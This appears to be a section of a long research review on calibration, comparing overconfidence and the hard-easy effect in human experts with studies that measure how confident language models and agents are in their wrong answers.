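The largest body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The volunteers assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes of questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. Their confidence, measured as the probability they gave the outcome they considered most likely, averaged 65.4%. Those outcomes occurred 63.3% of the time, so the forecasters were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. They also used the full range of confidence, and their more confident forecasts were generally right more often.

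The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced forecasters' overconfidence mainly by lowering their confidence, while working in teams reduced it mainly by raising their accuracy. Forecasters' self-rated expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy or calibration.

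Even these forecasters were overconfident when they felt certain. They were completely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence. In 1,000 forecasts, they would be certain of about 78 and wrong about 12 of those. Those 12 would make up only about 3% of the 367 wrong forecasts in total, but an overseer who took "100%" literally would check none of them.

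People can be underconfident on average and still make many confident errors. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, trainee anaesthetists answered 81% of 13 questions correctly but felt confident in only 64% of their answers. They were right more often when they felt confident (91%) than when they didn't (63%). But they gave so many confident answers that the 9% they got wrong made up about 31% of all errors. Half of the trainees made at least one confident error.

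### Does feedback explain the difference?

Experts seem to become well calibrated when they get fast, clear feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and bridge players learn within minutes whether they made their contract, but a doctor may never find out what happened to a patient. According to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), the psychologist James Shanteau concluded in 1992 that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their error rates. Many of the poorly calibrated experts in earlier studies had long experience but lacked such feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus that expert judgment develops only under certain conditions.

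Feedback on single answers isn't enough to correct someone's confidence, because calibration can only be measured over many judgments. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a client can see immediately how narrow an expert's range is, but may wait a long time to learn whether it contained the true value, and needs many ranges to judge whether the expert's "90%" ranges are right 90% of the time. Experts may therefore learn to give the narrow ranges that clients value and never learn how often those ranges miss.

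People who judge research rarely get feedback of this kind, and their confidence is about as uninformative as the theory predicts. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that experts' average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 when their ratings were correct and 3.46 when they were incorrect. For junior raters, the figures were 3.58 and 3.40. Both groups were only slightly less confident when they were wrong, and the experts were very slightly more confident in their incorrect ratings than the juniors were.

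Comparisons between professions can't show that feedback is the cause, because the professions differ in other ways. Weather forecasters face nearly the same question every day and answer with a number, whereas doctors meet a much wider range of problems and seldom give a percentage. Experiments are better evidence. Aiyer and colleagues cite two studies in which feedback during training improved the calibration of diagnoses. Telling clinicians to reflect on their decisions, or sending them on a course, did not seem to work.

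However, feedback alone does not easily explain why forecasters in the tournament were well calibrated. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, so the forecasters could have learned few outcomes in the first month. Yet their confidence that month averaged 59% and their accuracy 57%, a gap no larger than the one over the whole three years. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, although they had seen their scores updated every time a question closed. The hour of training before the first forecast most likely did more. It included a practice test with feedback, but also a warning against overconfidence and instruction to start from how often similar events had happened before.

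From the first day, the tournament's website also made forecasters give a probability to every possible outcome, which tends to prevent them from fixing on one, and the scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. The volunteers also cared enough about forecasting to spend hours on it each week. Feedback on stated confidence probably improves calibration, but people can also become well calibrated quickly if someone asks the question well and rewards accurate probabilities. Moore and colleagues note that the political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of their co-authors, were persistently overconfident. Those experts lacked incentives, training and practice as well as prompt feedback.

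### When most people are wrong

Confidence can mislead even well-calibrated people on certain questions. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) brought together 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. The tasks included general knowledge, judging which of two lines was longer, recognising words from a list and predicting other people's choices. On questions that most people got right, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. In all 16 experiments, the reverse was true on misleading questions, which in nearly every experiment meant those that most people got wrong.

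One question was whether Toronto or Venice is further north. The answer is Venice, but Canada's cold winters suggest Toronto. Koriat argues that people answer such questions by recalling a few clues and choosing the answer that most of them support, and that they feel more confident the more the clues agree. Because people draw on much the same clues, their confidence reflects how popular an answer is, whether or not it is right.

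An example shows how this reverses the usual link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose each person thinks of three clues, and each clue has a 70% chance of pointing to Toronto and a 30% chance of pointing to Venice. At least two clues will point to Toronto for 78.4% of people, who will wrongly choose it. All three will point to Toronto for 34.3% of people, so about 44% of those who choose Toronto will have unanimous clues. At least two clues will point to Venice for 21.6% of people, and all three will for 2.7%, so only 12.5% of those who choose Venice will have unanimous clues. The people who are wrong will therefore be much surer, on average, than those who are right, even though everyone has reasoned in the same way. If each clue instead had a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, confidence would be a useful guide to accuracy.

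Koriat argues that confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy because few questions lead most people to the wrong answer. When researchers pick questions at random, for example by drawing pairs of countries from a list and asking which has more people, most people get most of them right. Assembling many questions that most people get wrong takes deliberate effort. The choice of questions also affects measured overconfidence. In an earlier experiment that Koriat describes, people got 53% of informally chosen questions right and were strongly overconfident, but they got 72% of randomly chosen ones right and the overconfidence disappeared. Friedman's team deliberately chose difficult cases, so their results may make doctors look worse than they are with ordinary patients, though difficult cases are often the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

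### What could carry over to a model

Some of these results depend on arithmetic and would hold for any source. A model, like an expert, can become less overconfident on average by getting more answers right, without becoming any less confident in its wrong answers. For both, a single figure for overconfidence would not show how confident they are when wrong.

Koriat's reversal could also occur in models, because researchers often measure a model's confidence by how consistently it gives the same answer, as Wang did with Qwen3-8B. If a misleading pattern in the training data leads most attempts to the same wrong answer, agreement on that error will be high, and asking again will not expose it. Such errors could make up a larger share of the total as models improve. If a model learns to answer the questions on which its attempts used to disagree, but still gets the misleading ones wrong, it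 will make fewer errors, with higher average confidence in them. Only measurements on models can show whether they improve in this way.

Experts may also be confident when wrong because they carry their confidence beyond their field. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts learn when to trust their judgment on familiar problems, then stay just as confident on problems that look similar but work differently. The argument is theoretical, and most of the evidence in this section is about experts within their own fields. If models make the same mistake, it may be harder to notice, because a client knows that a dermatologist isn't a tax lawyer, but the same model answers questions about skin and tax in the same tone.

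The social reasons for human overconfidence are less likely to apply directly to AI models. Aiyer and colleagues note that people's confidence varies with their mood, personality and status, and that teams listen more to confident members. A model has no career to protect, though its training could still reward it for sounding confident. That would be a different cause and might need a different remedy.

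The clearest difference between human experts and models is how quickly anyone can check their calibration. Moore and colleagues needed three years and thousands of volunteers to collect their forecasts, and few doctors will ever see a table of how often the diagnoses they were 80% sure of were right. In an afternoon, an overseer can ask a model a thousand questions with known answers and count how many of the answers it gave with 90% confidence are correct. But the overseer would have to repeat the test whenever the company replaced the model, which can happen overnight, whereas a doctor's habits change slowly.

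## Why confidence falls too little on hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The internists in the last section, who stayed confident about cases they nearly always misdiagnosed, showed the overconfidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described both tendencies in 1977, in experiments that Plous summarises in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In one, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. In another, people predicted whether 12 stocks would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 65%. Overconfidence shrank as questions got easier, and once people got more than about 80% right, they often became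 underconfident.

If the same is true of AI models, a model that is well calibrated on one job may be overconfident on a harder one.

### How far confidence follows difficulty

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured how much confidence changes with difficulty. They analysed 35 people's answers to 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities has more people. They set the difficulty in advance by comparing the two numbers behind each question, assuming that cities of similar size are harder to tell apart. People got 81% of the easier half right and 58% of the harder half.

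The researchers then divided each person's change in average confidence by their change in accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and 0 means that confidence doesn't change. Twelve untrained people averaged 0.37. At that ratio, someone whose accuracy drops by 20 points becomes only about 7 points less confident. Eight specialists in this kind of research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, did best, but averaged only 0.60.

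Another 15 people had practised on similar questions, with feedback on their calibration. Over the whole test they were underconfident by 3 points, while the untrained group was overconfident by 6 points. Yet their ratio was only 0.30. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had practised on. Good calibration on one test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a harder one.

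### Noise is enough to produce the pattern

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) models stated confidence as a sound judgment plus random error. In this model, the error makes average confidence change less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions, even if people have no general tendency to be too sure.

Suppose a source answers 900 questions. Its chance of being right is 60% on 300 of them, 75% on another 300 and 90% on the rest. For half the questions in each group, it detects the difficulty correctly and gives its true chance of being right. For the other half, it can't tell how hard the question is and gives 60%, 75% or 90% at random.

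| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Average stated confidence | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | +7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |

The source isn't overconfident overall, since its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. But its random statements of confidence are never too low on hard questions or too high on easy ones. As a result, its confidence varies by only 15 points between hard and easy questions, while its accuracy varies by 30.

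Sorting the same answers by stated confidence makes the source look overconfident at 90%. It states 90% confidence in 300 answers, 200 to easy questions, 50 to medium ones and 50 to hard ones, and is right on 82.5% of them. Yet it is underconfident on the easy questions as a group. Erev and colleagues found both patterns when they reanalysed three earlier studies, and argue that this is why one line of research had concluded that people are underconfident and another that they are overconfident. An overseer usually sees only the stated confidence, and therefore encounters the overconfident pattern, in which noise alone makes the highest figures too high.

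### How much of the effect is an artefact

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. One problem is that scores on a short test depend partly on luck. Suppose four people each have a 75% chance of getting any question right, and each says so. If two happen to score 80% and two score 70%, the first pair will look underconfident and the second pair overconfident, though all four judged their chances correctly. Another problem is that the confidence scale has ends. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who is purely guessing can only err by overstating their confidence.

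Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After the correction, it fell by only 2.0 points for the same rise, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. They warn that the corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

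They also found that how the questions are chosen matters, as Koriat argues. Average confidence was 73% both in 95 data sets whose questions researchers had mostly picked informally and in 35 whose questions were drawn at random. But accuracy was 64% in the first group and 72% in the second. Even among sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence averaged 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones. Overconfidence therefore depends on more than difficulty, and questions that mislead people produce more of it than questions that are merely hard.

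Merkle shows mathematically, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, that almost anyone will display the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Luck makes accuracy vary on any test of limited length, so both a person who states the exact chance of being right on every question and a person who fills in confidence figures without reading the questions will look overconfident on the tests that go badly. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use the effect to tell good judges from bad ones or to identify what causes it.

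These objections don't explain all of the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted their questions by content before anyone answered them, so luck can't explain why confidence moved so much less than accuracy, though the ends of the scale may still explain part of it. Juslin and colleagues also accept that confidence may be consistently too high in some subjects and too low in others, but they doubt that this reflects a bias in how people think. That dispute matters little to an overseer, because confidence that is reliably too high on hard questions does the same harm whether noise or bias produces it.

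### The same effect in language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. It used six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, a test of spotting false answers, and LifeEval, a new test the paper introduced. Across the six sets, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%.

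That 9-point average covers a wide range. Ten of the 11 models were underconfident on the reading questions, where most of them got over 90% right. The logic puzzles were hard for some models and easy for others. GPT-4o got 36% of them right with an average confidence of 86%, so it was overconfident by 50 points. OpenAI's later model o3 was underconfident by 15 points, because it got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%.

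Such comparisons mix difficulty with everything else that differs between tests, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question describes a person by sex and an age already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing its subject or wording.

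The true probability comes from US government life tables. For a guess g and a margin r, it is

chance of success = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i)

where i runs from g − r to g + r, and the chance of living to age i takes into account the age the person has already reached. Because this gives the exact chance that a guess will succeed, nobody has to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers. The problem of lucky and unlucky scores therefore disappears.

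The hard-easy effect remained. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the chance of success rose by 82. That is a ratio of 0.56 on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure, close to the ratio for their specialists. The ends of the scale may contribute here too, since an estimate that should be 10% has much more room to be too high than too low.

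The models differed greatly, however. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
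| Rise in overconfidence per 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well, and neither could have done much better, since the best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8% accuracy. They differed in how well their confidence followed difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an early chat model, averaged 80% confidence and barely adjusted it for the margin or the person's age, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, adjusted almost fully. The size of the hard-easy effect can therefore differ greatly between similarly accurate language models.

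Memorisation may account for some of the reasoning models' advantage. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers for signs that they drew on specific values from the life tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, the three models with the lowest ECE. But it found them in fewer than 1% of responses from the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On responses with no sign of memorised values, those two still had a lower ECE than any chat model, though Sonnet 4's was only slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

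Doing well on LifeEval also didn't guarantee doing well on other tests. In the test of spotting false answers, the researchers showed each model an answer, presented it as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be right. About half the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of all 11 models. LifeEval states the margin in every question, so its difficulty is unusually easy to see. A legal argument or a piece of code has no such label to help the person checking it or the model that wrote it.

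### Harder tasks for newer models

More recent research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, finds severe overconfidence on hard work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) asked models to judge whether agents had succeeded at 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, against a true rate of 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the predictions about failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or more. On another set of long tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence averaged 77% halfway through, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

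Neither result includes easy tasks for comparison, so these agents might be overconfident on everything. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two sets of computer tasks, one harder than the other, and asked three models to estimate their chance of success before starting each task. GLM-5.2, the strongest, succeeded 73% of the time on the easier set and 62% on the harder one, while its overconfidence rose from 13 points to 15. The two small models' success rates fell by more than 20 points each, but their overconfidence rose by only 2 or 3 points. In all three models, confidence fell roughly 80% to 90% as much as success did, so the hard-easy effect was much weaker than in LifeEval.

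That average can hide large mistakes on single tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its prediction, but Qwen3.5-9B failed every time. Models may recognise difficulty only when it is extreme. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the very hardest problems as hard. For easier problems, their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded.

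A question can also be hard because of the material a model must search to answer it. Sánchez found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant financial documents to search, but became mildly overconfident when those documents were buried among others.

### Why better models may not escape the effect

People change the work they give a model as it improves. Once a model can reliably summarise a company's filings, a firm may ask it to value the company. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) predicts that when people choose their own tasks, more capable people will choose more complex ones because they have a better chance of earning the higher reward, and that overconfidence will push people toward still more complex tasks. If firms choose work for models in the same way, the tasks will get harder as models become more capable.

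A stronger model could then stop being overconfident on its old tasks but still be overconfident on the harder ones it is newly given. Suppose a model's confidence changes half as much as its accuracy from task to task, and the two are equal at 75%. On routine summaries, its accuracy is 95% and its stated confidence is 85%, so the overseer learns that it is underconfident and starts adding 10 points. The firm then gives it valuations, where its accuracy is 55% and its stated confidence is 65%. The overseer adds 10 points again and expects 75% accuracy, but should have subtracted 10.

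The overseer is also least able to notice the mistake when the work is new. They have few past answers to check the model's confidence against, and the correct result may take months to emerge or may be too difficult for them to judge.

This is an inference from the hard-easy effect. No study cited here has tracked successive models as they improved and took on harder work, and there are reasons to doubt the inference. Reasoning models adjusted their confidence well to difficulty on LifeEval, and GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models in its study on both sets of tasks. The accuracy at which a model is well calibrated could also fall as the model improves. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% right, and the specialists on a test where they got 58% right.

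Tests that give every model the same questions can't show whether stronger models are less overconfident on questions that are hard for them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks. All were overconfident. Overconfidence appeared to shrink with capability among Claude models, though Llama and GPT models showed no trend. But stronger models find the same tasks easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the Claude trend.

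A better test would compare successive models on tasks that are equally hard for each of them. Researchers could run every model many times on a large pool of tasks and pick out the ones it solves about half the time. They could then record its confidence and success in new attempts at those tasks, so that luck in the first round doesn't distort the comparison. The inference would hold if the newer models still averaged 75% confidence on tasks they solve half the time, but not if their confidence fell to about 50%.

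*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held difficulty constant across nine benchmarks and four models. Stated confidence still tended to be higher on right attempts than on wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74. But AUROC doesn't measure whether the confidence was too high. A firm could check for overconfidence in its own work by verifying a random sample of answers, including confident ones, each time it gives a new model a harder job.

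## Whether stronger AI models are surer of their wrong answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger language models were better calibrated than smaller ones. This seems to count against premise 1, that stronger models state higher confidence when they are wrong. But, as with the Brier score, a larger model can get a better calibration score just by making fewer mistakes.

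*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* explains this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence, q. If its accuracy, a, is lower than q, then

ECE = q − a

Suppose two models report 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their expected calibration errors are 35 and 15 percentage points. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, but both are equally sure of their wrong answers.

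The same thing happens when confidence varies. Suppose both models average 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, and are overconfident at every confidence level. Their ECEs are then 31 and 13 points, although they are equally confident, on average, when they are wrong.

### Comparing models on equal terms

The researchers tested eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions to see how much this matters in practice. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 or 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 or 120 billion. Each of the other five pairs was one model run with two different amounts of reasoning before answering. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE, meaning that the further ahead the stronger model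 was in accuracy, the better calibrated it tended to look.

That correlation doesn't prove the better calibration was an illusion, because a model that really judged its own answers better could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore made three comparisons that control for accuracy.

- **Same outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes the two models' accuracy equal.
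- **Same proportions.** They kept every question but reweighted the stronger model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. If the models were right 80% and 60% of the time, each of the stronger model's right answers would count as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.
- **Same candidates.** They had each model rate both models' answers to every question. This measures how well a model judges a given answer, so it says less about how sure a model is of its own mistakes.

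They then counted reversals, cases where the model with the better ordinary score scored worse in the controlled comparison. Between small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence signal, the score and the type of control. The highest rate was for the expected calibration error of stated confidence after reweighting.

Many of these reversals are too small to be sure of. The full set of 720 comparisons, including those between reasoning settings, had 265 reversals, but only 122 held up in at least 95% of repeated random redraws of the questions. A reversal rate also doesn't show how much surer one model was than the other.

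### Questions that both models get wrong

Premise 1 is easiest to test on questions that both models get wrong, because a difference in accuracy can't affect the result. Charts in an appendix to the study show that models often stated high confidence on these questions. Stated confidence was also worse than agreement among ten sampled answers at distinguishing questions both models got right from questions both got wrong. The charts don't give separate averages for large and small models, but the published scores are enough to estimate them.

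For example, the two Qwen2.5 models were both right or both wrong on 1,797 of the 2,841 science and computing questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Their accuracies imply that both were wrong on about 606 of these, or 33.7%. A wrong answer with confidence c adds c² to the Brier total. The small model's Brier score on the 1,797 questions was 0.284, so c² on its wrong answers averaged at most 0.284/0.337, or 0.84. Its average confidence on them was therefore at most √0.84, or 92%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE of 0.283 means that this average was at least 0.283/0.337, or 84%.

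The table shows the results of this method for the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 pairs on MMLU-Pro and on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. ECE is in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | ECE, all questions | ECE, same outcomes | Average confidence when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 32.8 | 27.0 | 67–80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72% | 20.6 | 27.6 | 69–82% |
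| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 29.9 | 18.3 | 77–88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 18.9 | 18.3 | 77–88% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 44.8 | 28.3 | 84–92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72% | 23.0 | 28.0 | 83–91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 57.3 | 49.4 | 84–91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 28.5 | 34.1 | 58–75% |

On all questions, the larger model's ECE was 11 to 29 points better. In three of the four comparisons, that advantage almost disappears once outcomes are matched, and the two models seem to have been about equally sure of their shared mistakes. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B was clearly less sure than the smaller model. The larger model was not clearly surer in any of them. (The GPT-OSS pair is a poor guide to the effect of size, because its matched scores in the published tables are identical to those for the reasoning comparisons, which should cover different questions.)

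The larger Qwen2.5 model did look more overconfident on tasks where an answer could be partly right. In a smaller test, the researchers asked both Qwen2.5 models to write programs and predict what fraction of the checks each program would pass. The larger model's ordinary ECE was 8.0 points better, but its ECE was 5.9 points worse on programs where the two models had the same score. A test of following several instructions at once showed a similar but smaller reversal.

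The clearest support for premise 1 came from extended reasoning, which made Qwen3-32B both more accurate and much surer of the mistakes it still made. On 600 factual questions, it got 31% right without reasoning and 42% right with it. On the questions it got wrong both ways, its average confidence rose from 52–71% without reasoning to 90–92% with it. On TriviaQA, its confidence in repeated mistakes rose from 56–74% to 82–89%. The smaller Qwen3-8B's confidence hardly changed, but it was already about 85–90% without reasoning.

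### Confident errors in leading models

All of those models are open and well behind the current leaders. Sánchez's September 2026 audit covered six stronger ones. When the relevant financial documents were mixed in with others, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. The stated confidence was 80 or more for 120 of these answers (72%) and less than 50 for only 15.

Sánchez's calibration tables allow a breakdown by model:

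| | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a stated confidence | Stated at 80 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 80.5% | 23 | 16 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 78.9% | 26 | 24 (92%) |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 23 | 18 (78%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 74.0% | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 67.5% | 31 | 22 (71%) |

Qwen3.8-Max and Muse-Spark 1.2 were equally accurate, but Muse-Spark was confident in 25 of its 32 errors and Qwen in 15 of 32, so something other than accuracy must explain the difference. The table can't show whether confident errors become more common as models improve, because it includes no weak models and Sánchez considers the accuracies too close to rank.

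Low confidence was a reliable sign of a wrong answer, but it was rare. The models gave a confidence below 60 for only 25 answers, 24 of which were wrong. They gave 90 or above for 564 answers, and 86 of those (15%) were wrong, about half of all the errors.

The 72% figure is probably too high, because the grader marked some correct answers as wrong, and those answers were likely to be confident. A provisional rescoring reduces the number of wrong answers and lowers the share stated with confidence of 80 or above to about 50%. Strong models still make many confident errors.

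### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

The best evidence of improvement comes from two OpenAI models released about two years apart. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and rate their confidence in each match. The boy's answer was the most formal, so a model that associates formal writing with age would attribute it to an adult.

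When the models saw the answers without any background, GPT-4o got 25% of the matches right with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 63% right with an average confidence of 64%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 61 percentage points to about 1. But DeepSeek V4, another recent model, got 23% right with an average confidence of 88%. Lee didn't test an earlier DeepSeek model, so this result can't show whether DeepSeek's models have improved.

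Average confidence includes right answers, whereas premise 1 is about wrong ones. Lee also reports the correlation r between confidence and correctness, and the standard deviation s of confidence. With average confidence m and accuracy a, these determine the average on wrong answers:

mean confidence on wrong answers = m − r × s × √(a/(1 − a))

For GPT-4o, across the four versions of the matching task, this is 84.6 + 0.273 × 7.6 × √(0.284/0.716), or about 86%. The second term is added because r was negative, meaning that GPT-4o was slightly surer when it was wrong. The same calculation for all six models gives:

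| | Accuracy, four versions | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 22% | 88% |

Confidence in wrong answers was about 23 points lower for the stronger of the two OpenAI models, the opposite of what premise 1 predicts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second most accurate model, had the highest confidence in its wrong answers, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee lower confidence in errors.

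GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence still didn't help to identify its errors. The correlation between its confidence and correctness was −0.015, so an overseer who checked its least confident matches would have found no more errors than one who checked the same number at random. The model expressed doubt about its answers to this task in general, but about as much for the right ones as for the wrong ones. It also refused to make any matches in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did.

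The comparison rests on three short texts about one subject, and Lee warns against treating the figures as typical. Sánchez found the same model very overconfident about financial documents, which is a good reason for caution. Guessing a stranger's age from a few sentences is obviously uncertain, but a misread filing can look just like a correctly read one. The newer model may have become better at recognising guesswork but not at noticing its own mistakes.

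### Predicting success at a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025) compared models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on the single programming tasks described earlier. Newer and larger models were usually no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though Claude models did improve.

A second experiment largely avoids the problem that stronger models find the same tasks easier. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. Every model predicted a success rate above 50%, and still did after seeing the results of its earlier contracts. More capable models tended to learn more from these results. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits, mainly by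 turning down more contracts. But Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

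These experiments mostly measure a model's confidence in an attempt before it is finished, which can differ from its confidence in a completed answer. Still, they show that experience with a task doesn't always make a model more realistic about its chances of success, and that stronger models don't always learn better from failure.

### Larger errors without narrower ranges

Stronger models can also make worse forecasts without being more overconfident. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ranked 29 models on an index that combines many benchmarks and tested them on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. Each model gave five percentiles for the future value, including the 90th, which the true value should stay below nine times out of ten.

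The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the probability the model gives to a value of z or less, y is the true value, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The loss is larger the further the forecast's probabilities are from what happened.

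In a simulated strategy game, stronger models made better forecasts at the shortest range (a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and performance) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). On records of measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962, the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for twenty weeks ahead. In artificial epidemics with accelerating growth and then a sudden fall, the correlation was −0.62. When the researchers made the growth steady but kept the fall, it was +0.61. The reversal therefore seems to require both accelerating growth and a break in it.

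Stronger models gave wider ranges, meaning they were less sure of their answers. Across all the models, the true value was below the 90th percentile only 61% of the time in the game and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks, when it should have been below it 90% of the time. Stronger models came closer to 90% in both cases, so by this measure they were less overconfident about how high the numbers could go.

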